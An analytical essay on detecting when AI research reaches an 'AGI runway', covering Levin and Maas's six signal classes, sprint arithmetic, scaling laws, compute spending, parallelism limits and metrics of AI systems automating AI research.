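# Measuring how close AI research is to an AGI runway, as an early warning for policymakers

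## What an AGI runway is and what an alarm would have to detect

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is hypothetical artificial intelligence (AI) at least as capable as humans in every cognitive domain. Many of the largest AI companies now aim to build it. Because AGI could bring large economic, scientific and military advantages, governments have reason to care who builds it first and how soon. Most forecasters estimate when AGI will arrive. A smaller body of work concerns an earlier point, at which a government could obtain AGI within a few years if it spent enough.

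In *Roadmap to a Roadmap*, a 2020 workshop paper, Levin and Maas named the period that starts at this moment the "runway". They modeled it on nuclear physics around 1942, when the theory of the atomic bomb was advanced enough for the Manhattan Project to turn it into a weapon. They argued that AI research may reach a comparable stage and that governments may then abruptly change their behavior. They also argued that policymakers need a shared set of progress indicators that would work as a fire alarm, telling everyone at once that precautions are due.

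### Surface area, runway and sprint

Levin and Maas use the Manhattan Project, which took about 0.4 percent of American GDP at its peak, to show the limits of money. They argue that even if the United States had started in 1932 and spent 4 or 40 percent of GDP on military uses of nuclear physics, it would probably still not have had a working bomb by 1935. The basic science was too immature, and nobody had yet broken the problem into engineering tasks that an official could fund, such as isotope separation, metallurgy and the explosive lenses that focus a blast inward.

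Over the following decade, the problem's "surface area" changed. The term, borrowed from the AI researcher Abram Demski, means the extent to which people and resources can work on a problem at the same time. A problem has a small surface area if solving it takes a chain of theoretical insights, each dependent on the one before, and a thousand extra researchers do little to shorten the chain. A bigger budget speeds up progress when the surface area is large, because the problem can be divided into well-defined tasks for many teams to work on in parallel.

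On this view, AGI research moves along a continuum. Before Alan Turing's 1950 paper on machine intelligence, money was almost irrelevant because hardly anyone had formulated the problem. The far end is the point where no scientific questions remain and success depends only on building hardware, supplying data or reassigning existing compute (the computing power that developers use to build and run AI systems). Levin and Maas could not say where on this continuum the field stood in 2020.

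The runway begins when the surface area has grown large enough for a crash program, or "sprint", to reach AGI. The criteria for a sprint are deliberately rough. It would have 10 to 100 times the resources of existing projects, which in 2020 only a few rich states, and no private companies, could have provided. It would shorten a path of a decade or more to about 3.5 years, as the Manhattan Project did, or at most 8 years, as the Apollo program did.

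The runway criteria translate into a formula, though Levin and Maas don't give one. Let T(k) be the number of years until AGI if someone runs a project with k times the resources of today's projects. The field is on the runway when T(1) is more than about 10 and T(k) is at most 8 for some k between 10 and 100.

The runway describes what would happen if a project spent much more than current ones do. Nobody can observe T(100) without spending a hundred times as much, so an alarm has to infer it from other evidence. The spending multiple, k, is measured against current projects, and those have grown. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that frontier AI companies are deploying more capital, as a share of American GDP, than the Manhattan and Apollo programs combined. A multiple of 10 to 100, which was a sensible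 description of a state program in 2020, therefore fits much less well in 2026.

Massive funding and strategic urgency would make a project a sprint, and it need not look like Los Alamos. Levin and Maas point out that a government could secretly support private firms, and that computing, unlike experimental physics, does not have to be concentrated at one site.

### Three scenarios

Whether an alarm can help at all depends on which of three situations the world is in.

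Levin and Maas thought the runway most likely lay ahead. Impressive systems already existed, but human-level thought might depend on basic operations that nobody had discovered, and no one had a plan that engineers could carry out. An alarm is meant for this case, because indicators of surface area would rise while researchers worked out the missing theory. Policymakers would then have some lead time, the interval between the warning and the event.

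The field may also have reached the runway by 2020 without noticing. OpenAI had just released GPT-3, a language model whose performance owed much to its scale. If scale was the main thing missing, then adding orders of magnitude more parameters, data and compute would lead to AGI, whether at GPT-5 or GPT-12. OpenAI has since reached GPT-6, which still fails some research debugging tasks that experienced humans can complete, as Chan and colleagues note, so the hypothesis remains open. If scaling does turn out to be enough, the runway was already open in 2020, and no government is known to have used it.

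In that situation, an alarm would go off at its first reading. It could not warn of the runway in advance, but it could still warn of a sprint if no state had started one. If a state had already started one in secret, the alarm would be useful for prompting others to look for it.

Levin and Maas considered this scenario relatively unlikely, based on how well-informed people behaved. Almost no leading laboratory claimed to have a full plan for AGI. None had secured even multibillion-dollar annual funding, although five technology companies had research budgets above $10 billion, and there were no credible rumors of a secret state project. The laboratories' silence, which Levin and Maas treated as significant evidence, has since ended, so their reasoning is now less reassuring. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said that the company is "confident we know how to build AGI as we have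 traditionally understood it" (quoted in *Against racing to AGI*, 2025). An executive who needs investors has reasons to sound confident, and the remark falls well short of a plan that outsiders can check.

The remaining possibility is that no runway ever appears. Hardware and software might improve for years without any clear route to AGI, until one discovery in mathematics or neuroscience, costing almost nothing to apply, makes existing machines generally intelligent. A huge budget would not have helped much at any stage. An alarm that tracks surface area would never sound in this case, however well designed, because there would be no runway to detect. Policymakers could not tell this case from one in which the runway is still decades away, since the alarm would be silent in both. Levin and Maas concede that only the sudden arrival of AGI would reveal the difference.

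The paper argues that such an outcome would be surprising, since the comparable precedents (the bomb, the moon landing, the Human Genome Project, the large physics experiments) were all completed through large-scale engineering. This is its weakest step, because those cases were selected for being engineering megaprojects. A list of discoveries that one person made at a desk would suggest the opposite. The case for taking the runway seriously needs only a more modest claim, since a substantial chance of a runway is enough to justify looking for one.

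### Why states might change course suddenly

For most of the history of AI policy, states could cooperate without giving up much. As Levin and Maas describe the situation in 2020, joining international rules brought good publicity and less competition, while breaking them brought modest gains, such as better tools for cyberwarfare. AGI would bring far larger gains, but it was distant and uncertain, so governments discounted it.

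Levin and Maas argue that the stability of this arrangement depended on each state believing that it could not sprint to AGI, however much money it spent. A state that believes this gives up little by holding back. Once basic research has produced the list of engineering tasks, a sprint becomes possible, and enough money appears to buy a decisive advantage. Each government can also reason that if it can sprint, so can its rival, and may start early to avoid coming second, even if it is unsure that the runway is open. Levin and Maas compare the situation to a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by defecting whatever the other does. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) argues instead that a race to superintelligence would be self-defeating.

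This argument makes two separate claims. The first is that the surface area grows in jumps, because a few theoretical breakthroughs account for most of the progress. If progress instead comes from smoothly growing inputs, the answer doesn't change on any particular day. The second is that governments will notice and act quickly. *IV. The Project*, a chapter of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* essay series on AGI, gives reasons to doubt this. When physicists such as Leo Szilard first warned that an atomic bomb was possible, colleagues dismissed it as remote. Opinion shifted as experimental results came in, and the government acted once most scientists were convinced. Aschenbrenner expects scientists, executives and officials to converge just as gradually on the view that AGI is close.

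The nuclear case fits both accounts. Belief spread over several years, and the decision to commit resources came later and separately. This picture is more useful for designing an alarm, because a slow change in expert opinion leaves evidence that an observer can track before any government commits itself.

Official attitudes have changed considerably since 2020, when Levin and Maas saw little sign that the United States or China feared the other would surprise it with AGI. In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The White House now declares on its *America's Super Intelligence Initiatives* page that America is in a race for "Super Intelligence" and intends to win it. Neither is a sprint in Levin and Maas's sense, and neither is evidence of a runway, since governments can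 adopt the language of a race before anyone has established that a runway exists.

A government has started an AGI project too early before. Between 1983 and 1993, the American defense research agency DARPA spent about $100 million a year on its Strategic Computing Initiative, trying to build something close to what people now call AGI. Levin and Maas judge that the agency wrongly believed it was on the runway. Fear of a rival can lead to the same error. According to *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025), several Manhattan Project scientists came to think that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had driven much of the haste in building the bomb. A state that starts on a false belief can also prompt others to start, since an American national project would likely alarm other nations, according to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025). Levin and Maas argue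 that even if nine sprints toward AGI failed, the tenth could still be dangerous.

### Six classes of signal

Since nobody can measure surface area directly, Levin and Maas propose six classes of evidence from which to estimate it.

1. Researchers can list sub-problems which, solved separately, would add up to AGI.
2. They know the production function, the relation between inputs such as compute, data and training time and the progress these yield.
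3. Progress depends more on hardware and software that money can buy than on discoveries that only rare talent can make.
4. Several approaches to each likely bottleneck are available at once, so that one failure does not stop the whole program.
5. Experiments return results quickly, which lets a program try an idea, correct it and try again.
6. Laboratories and governments behave as if they knew something, for instance by suddenly raising far more money or turning nationalistic in their research policy.

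The first five criteria concern the research problem, and the last concerns people who may have private information about it. The paper calls the criteria necessarily vague because, if they were fully concrete, it would already be clear how close the runway is. That is a fair defense of a first sketch, but it leaves the paper with no numerical thresholds for issuing a warning and no rule for cases in which the signals conflict.

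### Four events that a warning might concern

When people say "AGI is coming", they can mean any of at least four different events, and an alarm built to detect one would be poor at detecting the others.

*The runway opens* when a sufficiently large program could reach AGI within a few years. Nothing visible need happen on that day.

*A sprint begins* when a state commits the resources. This is a decision, and the state may base it on a mistake.

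Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as starting when AI systems speed up AI research so much that advances that would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. They focus on a version driven by software alone, in which better systems do more and better research, which in turn produces better systems. In September 2026, they judged that productivity gains from automation had not reached the level needed to trigger this, although newer systems were probably approaching it. They leave a precise test for the onset to future work.

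An intelligence explosion may never happen. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) presents a model in which an explosion requires fast enough growth in both the range of research tasks that AI can perform and the research output it delivers per unit of compute. Neither can make up for the other. With both rates calibrated on recent progress, a software-driven explosion occurred in 49 percent of the simulations.

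*AGI is near* when it will arrive soon on the path the world is actually taking. How near it is depends heavily on the definition. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report mostly drafted by language models and checked by human researchers, reviews a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median forecast in that survey was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, which also requires employers to adopt the machines. The report defines AGI more loosely than Levin and Maas do, as systems able to perform most economically valuable work at human level or above. It also separates the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that developed it, from its wide use and its effects on society. A computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist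 who expects no major effect on jobs before 2045 can therefore both be right.

The four may not happen in a fixed order. The 2020 paper roughly assumes this sequence: the runway opens, a state sprints, AGI comes into view, and an intelligence explosion follows. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) likewise treats recursive improvement as one of four paths that lead beyond AGI once it exists. But Chan and colleagues think that AI research may be automated before most other work, because it is digital and has many clear measures of success, which would allow the explosion to come first. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) raises the possibility that superintelligence might develop only slowly after AGI, in which case AGI could arrive without an explosion.

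A hypothetical history shows how this affects an alarm. In the first year, a government receives an exaggerated report of a rival's progress and begins a sprint. Essential theory is missing, and most of the money goes into hardware for methods that do not work. In the third year, AI companies hand nearly all of their research to AI systems, and an intelligence explosion starts, with progress that used to take two years now taking two months. In the fourth year, the automated researchers find the missing theory. Only engineering remains, so the runway opens. AGI is also near, because the companies will finish within months whether or not any government pays.

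Suppose three alarms were running. The first tracked government spending and sounded in the first year, correctly detecting a sprint but three years before there was a runway. The second tracked the automation of research and correctly sounded in the third year, but it did not measure whether a larger budget would have helped. The third tracked surface area and sounded only in the fourth year, which left policymakers a few months to respond. Under the literal 2020 criteria, the third alarm might never have sounded, because by the time a sprint could have succeeded, the path to AGI without one was already shorter than a decade.

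A runway and a software-driven explosion need different alarms because they depend on inputs in different ways. A runway exists if progress speeds up greatly when someone adds 10 or 100 times the resources. A software-driven explosion is an acceleration that sustains itself while compute and human labor stay fixed. Either can occur without the other. Chan and colleagues report that, on the limited data available, such an explosion is impossible if research experiments need proportionally more compute as the largest training runs grow. It is unknown whether they do. If they do, automated research would stall for lack of hardware, and a state that could buy much more hardware might have a runway. If good ideas instead need little compute to test, AI systems could improve quickly on existing hardware, and government money would add little.

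Researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) named milestones that would considerably change their minds. Coding ability came up eight times, often together with the length of the tasks that AI systems can complete alone. Gains in researchers' productivity came up three times, with one participant looking for a tenfold increase. These are sensible signs that AI is taking over AI research, but they give little evidence of whether the remaining obstacles to AGI divide into parallel tasks. All of them could look the same even if a single unsolved problem were holding up everything else.

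Forecasts of AGI's arrival fail as runway indicators for a different reason. They normally assume that investment will continue on its present course. A forecaster could therefore expect AGI in twelve years while the runway is already open and a sprint would take only four. In the notation above, T(1) is 12 and T(100) is 4, and this gap is what makes a sprint attractive. Forecasts will clearly show when T(1) itself falls to two or three years, but a sprint would then save a state much less time.

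The most important date for policymakers may be a fifth one, when a government comes to believe that the runway is open. That belief triggers a sprint whether or not it is true, and it may form in secret. To help prevent the race that Levin and Maas feared, an alarm must therefore detect the runway accurately and do so before two rival governments reach the same conclusion on their own.

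## Measuring whether more money would buy faster progress

Once AI research is on the runway, a government can reach AGI sooner by spending more money. The time saved depends on what share of the remaining work can be done in parallel. Nobody can observe that share directly, but the five technical signals that Levin and Maas proposed are ways to estimate it.

### An illustration: how much of the work must divide

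Suppose AGI is ten years away at the current pace. Let s be the share of those ten years that goes to work a project can divide, and let k be the factor by which the project multiplies its resources. The time left, as a fraction of the original ten years, is

(1 − s) + s/k

The indivisible part takes as long as before, and the divisible part takes 1/k as long. Engineers use the same formula, Amdahl's law, to calculate how much faster a program will run on many processors.

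With ten times the resources, s would have to be about 0.72 to cut a ten-year timeline to 3.5 years, the length of the Manhattan Project, but only about 0.22 to cut it to 8 years, the outer limit for a sprint. These figures are illustrative because nobody has measured s for AGI research.

A hundredfold increase in resources lowers the requirements only slightly, to about 0.66 and 0.20. If s is 0.72, no budget can finish the job in less than 2.8 years. Past a certain point, then, how much of the work money can speed up matters far more than how much money there is. The gap between 0.22 and 0.72 also shows how loose the definition of a runway is. At 0.22, the field would count as being on the runway even though almost four-fifths of the decade would go to work that money cannot speed up.

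The formula leaves out several factors with opposing effects. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a paper on human effort in AI-assisted work, discusses two of them. Under Brooks's law, the communication burden grows with the square of a team's size. Ten people form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. Under Gustafson's law, people who get more processors tend to take on a bigger problem instead of finishing the old one sooner, much as AI companies with more chips have trained larger models.

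The formula also treats the indivisible work as fixed. If that work is a search for one missing idea, several teams with different guesses may find it sooner than one team would, so the formula can be too pessimistic. The value of s also changes, because a theoretical advance can turn indivisible work into tasks that can be divided among teams.

### Known sub-problems

A project can divide up its work only if someone can specify it. One could measure this by asking separate groups of researchers to list what remains to be done between current systems and AGI, then checking how far the lists agree and how many items come with a method that a team could start on immediately. Levin and Maas add that such a list presupposes a goal about as clear as detonating a bomb or landing on the moon. AI research has no goal that clear. Sarma and colleagues attribute some of the disagreement over AGI to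 differing definitions, but they also report that people with the same background, employer and evidence still often disagree sharply about when AGI will arrive.

Most of the available evidence is what companies say they plan to do. In October 2026 the AI company Anthropic filed its *Form S-1* (2026), the registration statement for a stock-market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentator's close reading of the filing, describes the core business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems build better AI systems. It also reports the company's claim that it will lose to its rivals if it does not achieve this.

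That is a plan for finding the remaining ideas, but it doesn't name them. It is as if the Manhattan Project's planners had proposed in 1942 to train better physicists instead of listing problems such as isotope separation and metallurgy. The plan may work, but it is weak evidence that anyone has a list of sub-problems.

Several prominent researchers think no such list could be complete yet. Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, regards language models as a dead end and works on world models, which learn to predict how a situation will change. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus is the source of Levin and Maas's suggestion that human-level thought may rest on undiscovered basic operations.

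Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, holds a quite different position from these two, though people often group him with them because he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that AGI is about a decade away. He lists known gaps, such as the inability to keep learning after training, and considers them difficult but tractable. He also describes a "march of nines", in which each step in reliability, from 90 to 99 to 99.9 percent, takes about as much work as the last. A decade of hard but identifiable work is close to what Levin and Maas meant by a runway, provided the work can be divided. LeCun's view implies that there is no runway yet, at least for language models.

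A test could start from a weakness that critics such as LeCun and Marcus blame on missing ideas and that developers expect to fix through ordinary work. Difficulty learning from experience over several weeks is a good candidate. Evaluators would measure this kind of learning in successive models that use the same basic method and ever more compute. Steady improvement would support the developers' view, while no improvement across a hundredfold increase in compute would support the critics'. If the weakness disappeared only after someone introduced a new technique, the evaluators would need to check whether earlier roadmaps had included that technique. If none had, the roadmaps were incomplete, and the next one would deserve less trust.

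*What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, an essay from around the start of 2025, proposes a cruder test, counting breakthroughs. It counts one major breakthrough in the roughly two years between OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 models, the training of models to reason step by step. It defines AGI as AI that can cost-effectively replace humans in more than 95 percent of economic activity. Reaching AGI within three or four years would require at least one advance of that size every year, preferably in continuous learning, the use of outside knowledge, or long, messy tasks.

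Models still struggle with messy tasks. In November 2026 Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, reported testing six models on real tasks from its own work, including the two that led its index of AI capabilities. None met Epoch's standard for an employee. Both sides can explain this result, since the cause could be a missing idea or the need for a few more years of the gradual progress Karpathy describes. Repeating the same tasks on later models would distinguish these explanations better than any single score.

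The most serious problem with a roadmap is that it can't include ideas nobody has had yet. If several roadmaps agree, they may all be missing the same ideas. A roadmap's length is also ambiguous, because researchers add items both when they understand a problem better and when they discover it is harder than they thought.

### The production function

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) divides the relation between research inputs and progress into two links. The first is from compute and algorithms to the capabilities of a finished model, and the second is from research effort to better algorithms. Spending can affect progress through either link.

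Researchers know the first link best, in the form of scaling laws. The basic one is still the "Chinchilla" law, which Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next fragment of text. N is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of text fragments in its training data. E is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The researchers fitted the constants A, B, α and β to the results of many training runs, and found α to be about 0.34 and β about 0.28.

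Training compute is roughly proportional to N times D, so a project with a hundred times the compute could multiply each by ten. The two shrinking terms would then fall to about 46 and 52 percent of their former size. This hundredfold increase, the top of the sprint range, would therefore roughly halve the part of the error that scale can remove. If the project ran out of text and could increase only N, the data term would not shrink. Chan and colleagues cite a projection that the supply of internet text will grow too slowly to sustain even the current pace of progress past 2028.

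Loss is a poor guide to what a model can do, so Cunningham and colleagues use the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many benchmarks. They estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 15 points for each tenfold increase.

Their figures allow a rough estimate of how much time a sprint would save. Training compute at the frontier has grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. Epoch AI puts the rate for language models since 2020 at about fivefold, with a 90 percent interval of four to six. If better algorithms also cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year, the combined effect equals a 12- to 15-fold increase in compute every year. A sudden tenfold increase in training compute would then put a project only 10 or 11 months ahead of the ordinary trend, and a hundredfold increase would put it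 20 to 22 months ahead. Even the hundredfold increase falls just short of the two years a sprint must save to shorten a ten-year timeline to eight.

The answer changes if private spending stalls. Cunningham and colleagues think power, capital or economic growth may limit future increases in compute. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at the same rate, a tenfold increase in compute would be worth about 2.1 years of progress, and a hundredfold increase about 4.2. A runway could therefore open because companies ran out of money, without any new discovery. These figures are simple arithmetic on uncertain estimates. They assume that AGI lies on the present curve, which LeCun denies, and they ignore the possibility that a bigger budget would also speed up the search for better algorithms.

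Algorithmic efficiency is the weakest number in that calculation. It is the inverse of the compute that a developer needs to reach a given level of capability. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year, and Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months. Over five years the differences become enormous:

| What the estimate covers | Gain per year | Gain over five years |
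| --- | --- | --- |
| Initial training on text, small models | 1.5-fold | 8-fold |
| Initial training on text, frontier scale | 2.5-fold | 100-fold |
| Initial training on text, 2024 estimate | 3-fold | 240-fold |
| Entire development process, 2025 estimate | 3.5-fold | 525-fold |
| All software improvements, doubling every 4.5 months | 6.3-fold | 10,000-fold |
| Entire development process, 2026 estimate | 10-fold | 100,000-fold |

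The estimates differ partly because the higher ones include later stages of training. But the gap between small models and frontier scale raises a deeper problem. If some new methods help only in very large training runs, then part of the progress that seems to come from better ideas really comes from more compute. Chan and colleagues give the example of the transformer, the design behind modern language models, which brings much larger gains at high compute than at low compute. If progress depends on scale in this way, a sprint would get more out of existing ideas by running them at larger scale, and a stall in compute would slow algorithmic progress too. The 2.1 and 4.2 years above would then understate the value of the extra compute.

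In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. This training has driven much of the recent progress in mathematics and coding, but Cunningham and colleagues describe its scaling laws as largely unpublished. Its early gains may also overstate how much progress further spending would buy. If reinforcement learning makes up 1 percent of a training budget, a developer can do ten times as much of it by increasing the total budget by 9 percent. Once it makes up nearly the whole budget, another tenfold increase requires almost ten times the total budget.

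Public data are getting worse just when an early warning system would need them. The largest training run known to Epoch AI produced Grok 4, a 2025 model from Elon Musk's company xAI, and used about 5 × 10^26 arithmetic operations. Cunningham and colleagues note that figures for training compute have been scarce since 2024. Outsiders' estimates of trends may therefore look precise but reflect only the models that companies chose to describe.

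### Capital intensiveness

Levin and Maas's list includes capital intensiveness because money buys chips more reliably than it buys insight. The obvious measure is how developers divide their research budgets between compute and people. Epoch AI compiled these figures for Anthropic and for MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese companies that had to publish their accounts when they listed on the stock market.

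| | Anthropic, 2025 | MiniMax, first nine months of 2025 | Z.ai, first half of 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Research compute | $4.1 billion (42% of expenses) | $142 million (45%) | $183 million (59%) |
| Staff | $2.9 billion (30%), including other costs | $48 million (15%) | $72 million (23%) |
| Research compute per dollar of staff | $1.40 | $3.00 | $2.50 |

The staff figures cover all employees at each company, including salespeople, so spending on research compute exceeds research pay by more than the last row shows. The Anthropic column is based on press reports of the company's projections, and Epoch AI calls those figures somewhat speculative.

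The later filing supports the same conclusion. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* estimates that training, research and internal use took at least $5.93 billion of the company's $8.95 billion compute bill in the first half of 2026, against at least $1.20 billion of $2.33 billion a year earlier. On those estimates, spending on these uses rose almost fivefold. Staff numbers at frontier companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues cite. Unless pay per person has also risen sharply, research is becoming more capital-intensive.

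Spending shares indicate only the effect of small changes in a research budget. Economists have shown that when a firm minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which output rises when the firm adds 1 percent of that input. If compute takes 70 percent of the research budget, 1 percent more compute yields about 0.7 percent more research effort. A sprint would be a much larger change, and its effect depends on how easily chips can replace researchers. If they can do so easily enough that the shares stay constant, ten times the compute with the same staff gives about five times the research effort. If each researcher can use only so many chips, it gives hardly any more.

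Whitfill and Wu used changes in the relative prices of labor and compute to test which is closer to the truth, but their results were inconclusive. Cunningham and colleagues suggest an experiment that would give research teams randomly chosen amounts of staff and compute. As a much cheaper substitute, they propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. A survey used as an alarm for the runway should include the same question with factors of ten and a hundred. The answers would be opinions, and managers who want larger budgets have reason to exaggerate, but this survey would address the runway more directly than any other proposal here.

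The size of a compute bill also doesn't show what the compute is for. One estimate is that in 2024 OpenAI used 10 percent of its research compute for final training runs and 90 percent for experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model. Some research compute now runs AI systems that do researchers' work, so it functions as labor even though an accountant would record it as capital. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months.

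Physical limits also restrict how far anyone can multiply the spending. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or close to $40 billion a year. Ten times that is $400 billion, and a hundred times is $4 trillion. Worldwide capital spending on AI is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI, which also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. A state could therefore gather a good deal of extra compute by redirecting existing chips. But it could not soon get a hundredfold increase over today's leading developers by any means, so the upper half of the 2020 sprint range is mostly of theoretical interest.

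### Parallelism

A project with a good list and plenty of chips can still run out of useful work to do in parallel. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard growth models leave out this limit. In those models, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but enough researchers could still make progress arbitrarily fast. His counterexample is a factory that builds robots. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find improvements, install them and test them, probably over several rounds.

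Trammell proposes that effective research effort equals whichever is scarcer: the researchers and equipment available, or the capacity to divide their work, coordinate it and combine the results. He thinks researchers and equipment have usually been scarcer. He is writing about a sudden abundance of AI researchers, but a government that multiplied a research budget by ten would also be limited by the capacity to divide and coordinate the work.

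He also suggests a way to find the group size at which additional AI agents would mostly repeat one another's work or get in one another's way. Experimenters would give larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as cutting the cost of training NanoGPT, a small language model popular for experiments, and measure how far each group got in a fixed period. Fixing the period separates the effect of crowding from the tendency of ideas to get harder to find as a field advances. Repeating the experiment with better coordination tools would show how quickly that group size changes.

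Trammell says that researchers have barely studied the question, so an alarm would have no baseline from 2025 or 2026. The experiment would also tend to overstate how much more money could speed up progress toward AGI. Training a small model more cheaply is a goal with a clear score and quick results, and the problems that separate current systems from AGI may have neither. If extra money did little to speed up progress on NanoGPT, that would be strong evidence against a sprint working, but a large speedup would be much weaker evidence that one would work.

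Levin and Maas used "parallelism" slightly differently, to mean the number of approaches available for each bottleneck. An observer would measure this by counting the approaches that have their own funding and results, including LeCun's world models. A dispute over basic methods therefore lowers the reading on sub-problems, because researchers disagree about what the sub-problems are, but it may raise the reading on parallelism, because researchers have other approaches to pursue if language models stall.

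It is easy to overcount distinct approaches. Five companies that train similar models on similar data are pursuing little more than one approach. Copies of a single model working as AI researchers also add little variety, since they share its biases. As Trammell puts it, a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr.

### Feedback speed

Even a perfectly organized project has to wait for results. The longest wait in AI research appears to be the training run, which Chan and colleagues say can currently take three months or more. A 3.5-year sprint has room for at most 14 such runs in a row, and an 8-year sprint for 32, with no time between runs to think. Whether 14 is enough depends on how many lessons researchers can learn only from full-scale runs done one after another.

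Most experiments are smaller and presumably much quicker, but there is little public information on how long they take. Cunningham and colleagues say that even the composition of experimental compute is unclear. The crucial question is how well small experiments predict large ones. Researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small models, as the scaling laws show, but they can see the value of other methods only at frontier scale. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence of how much slow processes hold back overall progress.

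Companies could report the median time from proposing an experiment to acting on its result, separately for each kind of problem, because an overall average would hide slow feedback on the problems that limit progress. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training a model, and quick feedback lets researchers make one of them a hundred times cheaper. The total cost falls only to 50.5 percent of the original, and further savings depend almost entirely on the other process. Cunningham and colleagues expect rapid gains where checking a result takes few resources, as in making a finished model run faster, and smaller gains where it takes many, as in designing a new architecture.

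The length of a training run can also mislead, because developers partly choose it. If algorithms become three times as efficient, a developer can match last year's three-month run in one month, or spend another three months training a better model. Companies under competitive pressure may well train the better model. Their runs would then take as long as before, even though feedback at any fixed level of capability would come three times faster. Developers can also improve a model repeatedly after its main training run. An alarm should therefore track both the time needed to reach a fixed level of capability and the length of the largest runs.

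Anthropic buys computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware. A government that ordered chips on the same terms at the start of a 3.5-year sprint would spend roughly a third of it waiting for them, unless it took over machines others were already using.

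## Measuring how much AI research is done by AI

Levin and Maas's 2020 list does not include AI systems that do AI research, but most proposals from 2026 put that signal first. Sarma and colleagues call it the leading indicator most relevant to rapid gains in capability, and Chan and colleagues put it first among the things policymakers should be able to see inside AI companies.

The share of AI research done by AI matters for a runway because it affects how many problems a well-funded project can work on at once. In 2020 a rich state could have bought far more chips than any laboratory owned, but it could not have hired good researchers in the same proportion. They take years to train, and even now the leading companies employ only thousands of them. If an AI system can do a researcher's work, a project can add researchers by running more copies. A government can then get more research labor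 by buying compute, and it can assign many automated researchers at once to problems that used to wait for a scarce specialist.

Chan and colleagues estimate how large such a workforce could be. OpenAI alone has enough compute to generate about 10^13 tokens a day, where tokens are the fragments of text that language models read and write. Models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours on a set of AI research tasks. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or 2 million to 200 million allowing for a tenfold error either way. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more compute to run than today's. It also doesn't account for the limits Trammell describes on dividing up research, which a workforce of that size would surely run into.

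### Time horizons

The best-known measure comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR collects tasks in software engineering, cybersecurity and machine learning and times skilled people doing them. It runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the time a person needs. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50 percent. A two-hour horizon means the model succeeds on about half of the tasks that take a person two hours, however long the model takes.

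*When AI builds itself*, Anthropic's 2026 account of how it uses its own Claude models, reports that the horizon grew in two years from about four minutes, for Claude Opus 3, to about 12 hours, for Claude Opus 4.6. The horizon used to double about every seven months. Anthropic estimates that it has recently doubled every four months, and Chan and colleagues estimate about every three.

The current tasks are too short to measure the newest models fully. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview, a model from spring 2026, reached at least 16 hours, which is about the longest those tasks can measure. To measure anything higher, METR would need longer tasks and people willing to spend days or weeks on each one. Without new measurements, forecasts depend heavily on the assumed doubling time. Starting from 16 hours, a doubling time of four months gives about 1,000 hours after two years,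 or six months of full-time work, while a doubling time of seven months gives about 170 hours, or one month.

A long horizon is also weaker evidence of automated research than it looks. Wiblin points out in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* that METR's tasks are fairly cleanly specified and are the kind of work AI does best. Software engineering is only one part of AI research, and staff spend less time on it as AI takes it over. The people METR times on these tasks are also new to the code. Someone who worked with it every day might need only a tenth of the time in some cases, so a 16-hour task could take the employee the model would replace less than two hours.

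Wiblin also reports METR's rule of thumb that, at the 50 percent success horizon, a model always completes about a third of the tasks, sometimes completes another third, and never completes the rest. A company can retry the tasks that the model sometimes fails, but it still needs people for those the model never completes.

Even so, the time horizon has an advantage over every measure in the next few paragraphs, which is that an outside organization produces it.

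### Shares of code and shares of research

Anthropic says that Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code merged into the company's codebase in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. The figure is the share of merged lines that Anthropic can attribute to Claude. Anthropic considers it conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's code and the remaining lines include automatically generated files that no person wrote.

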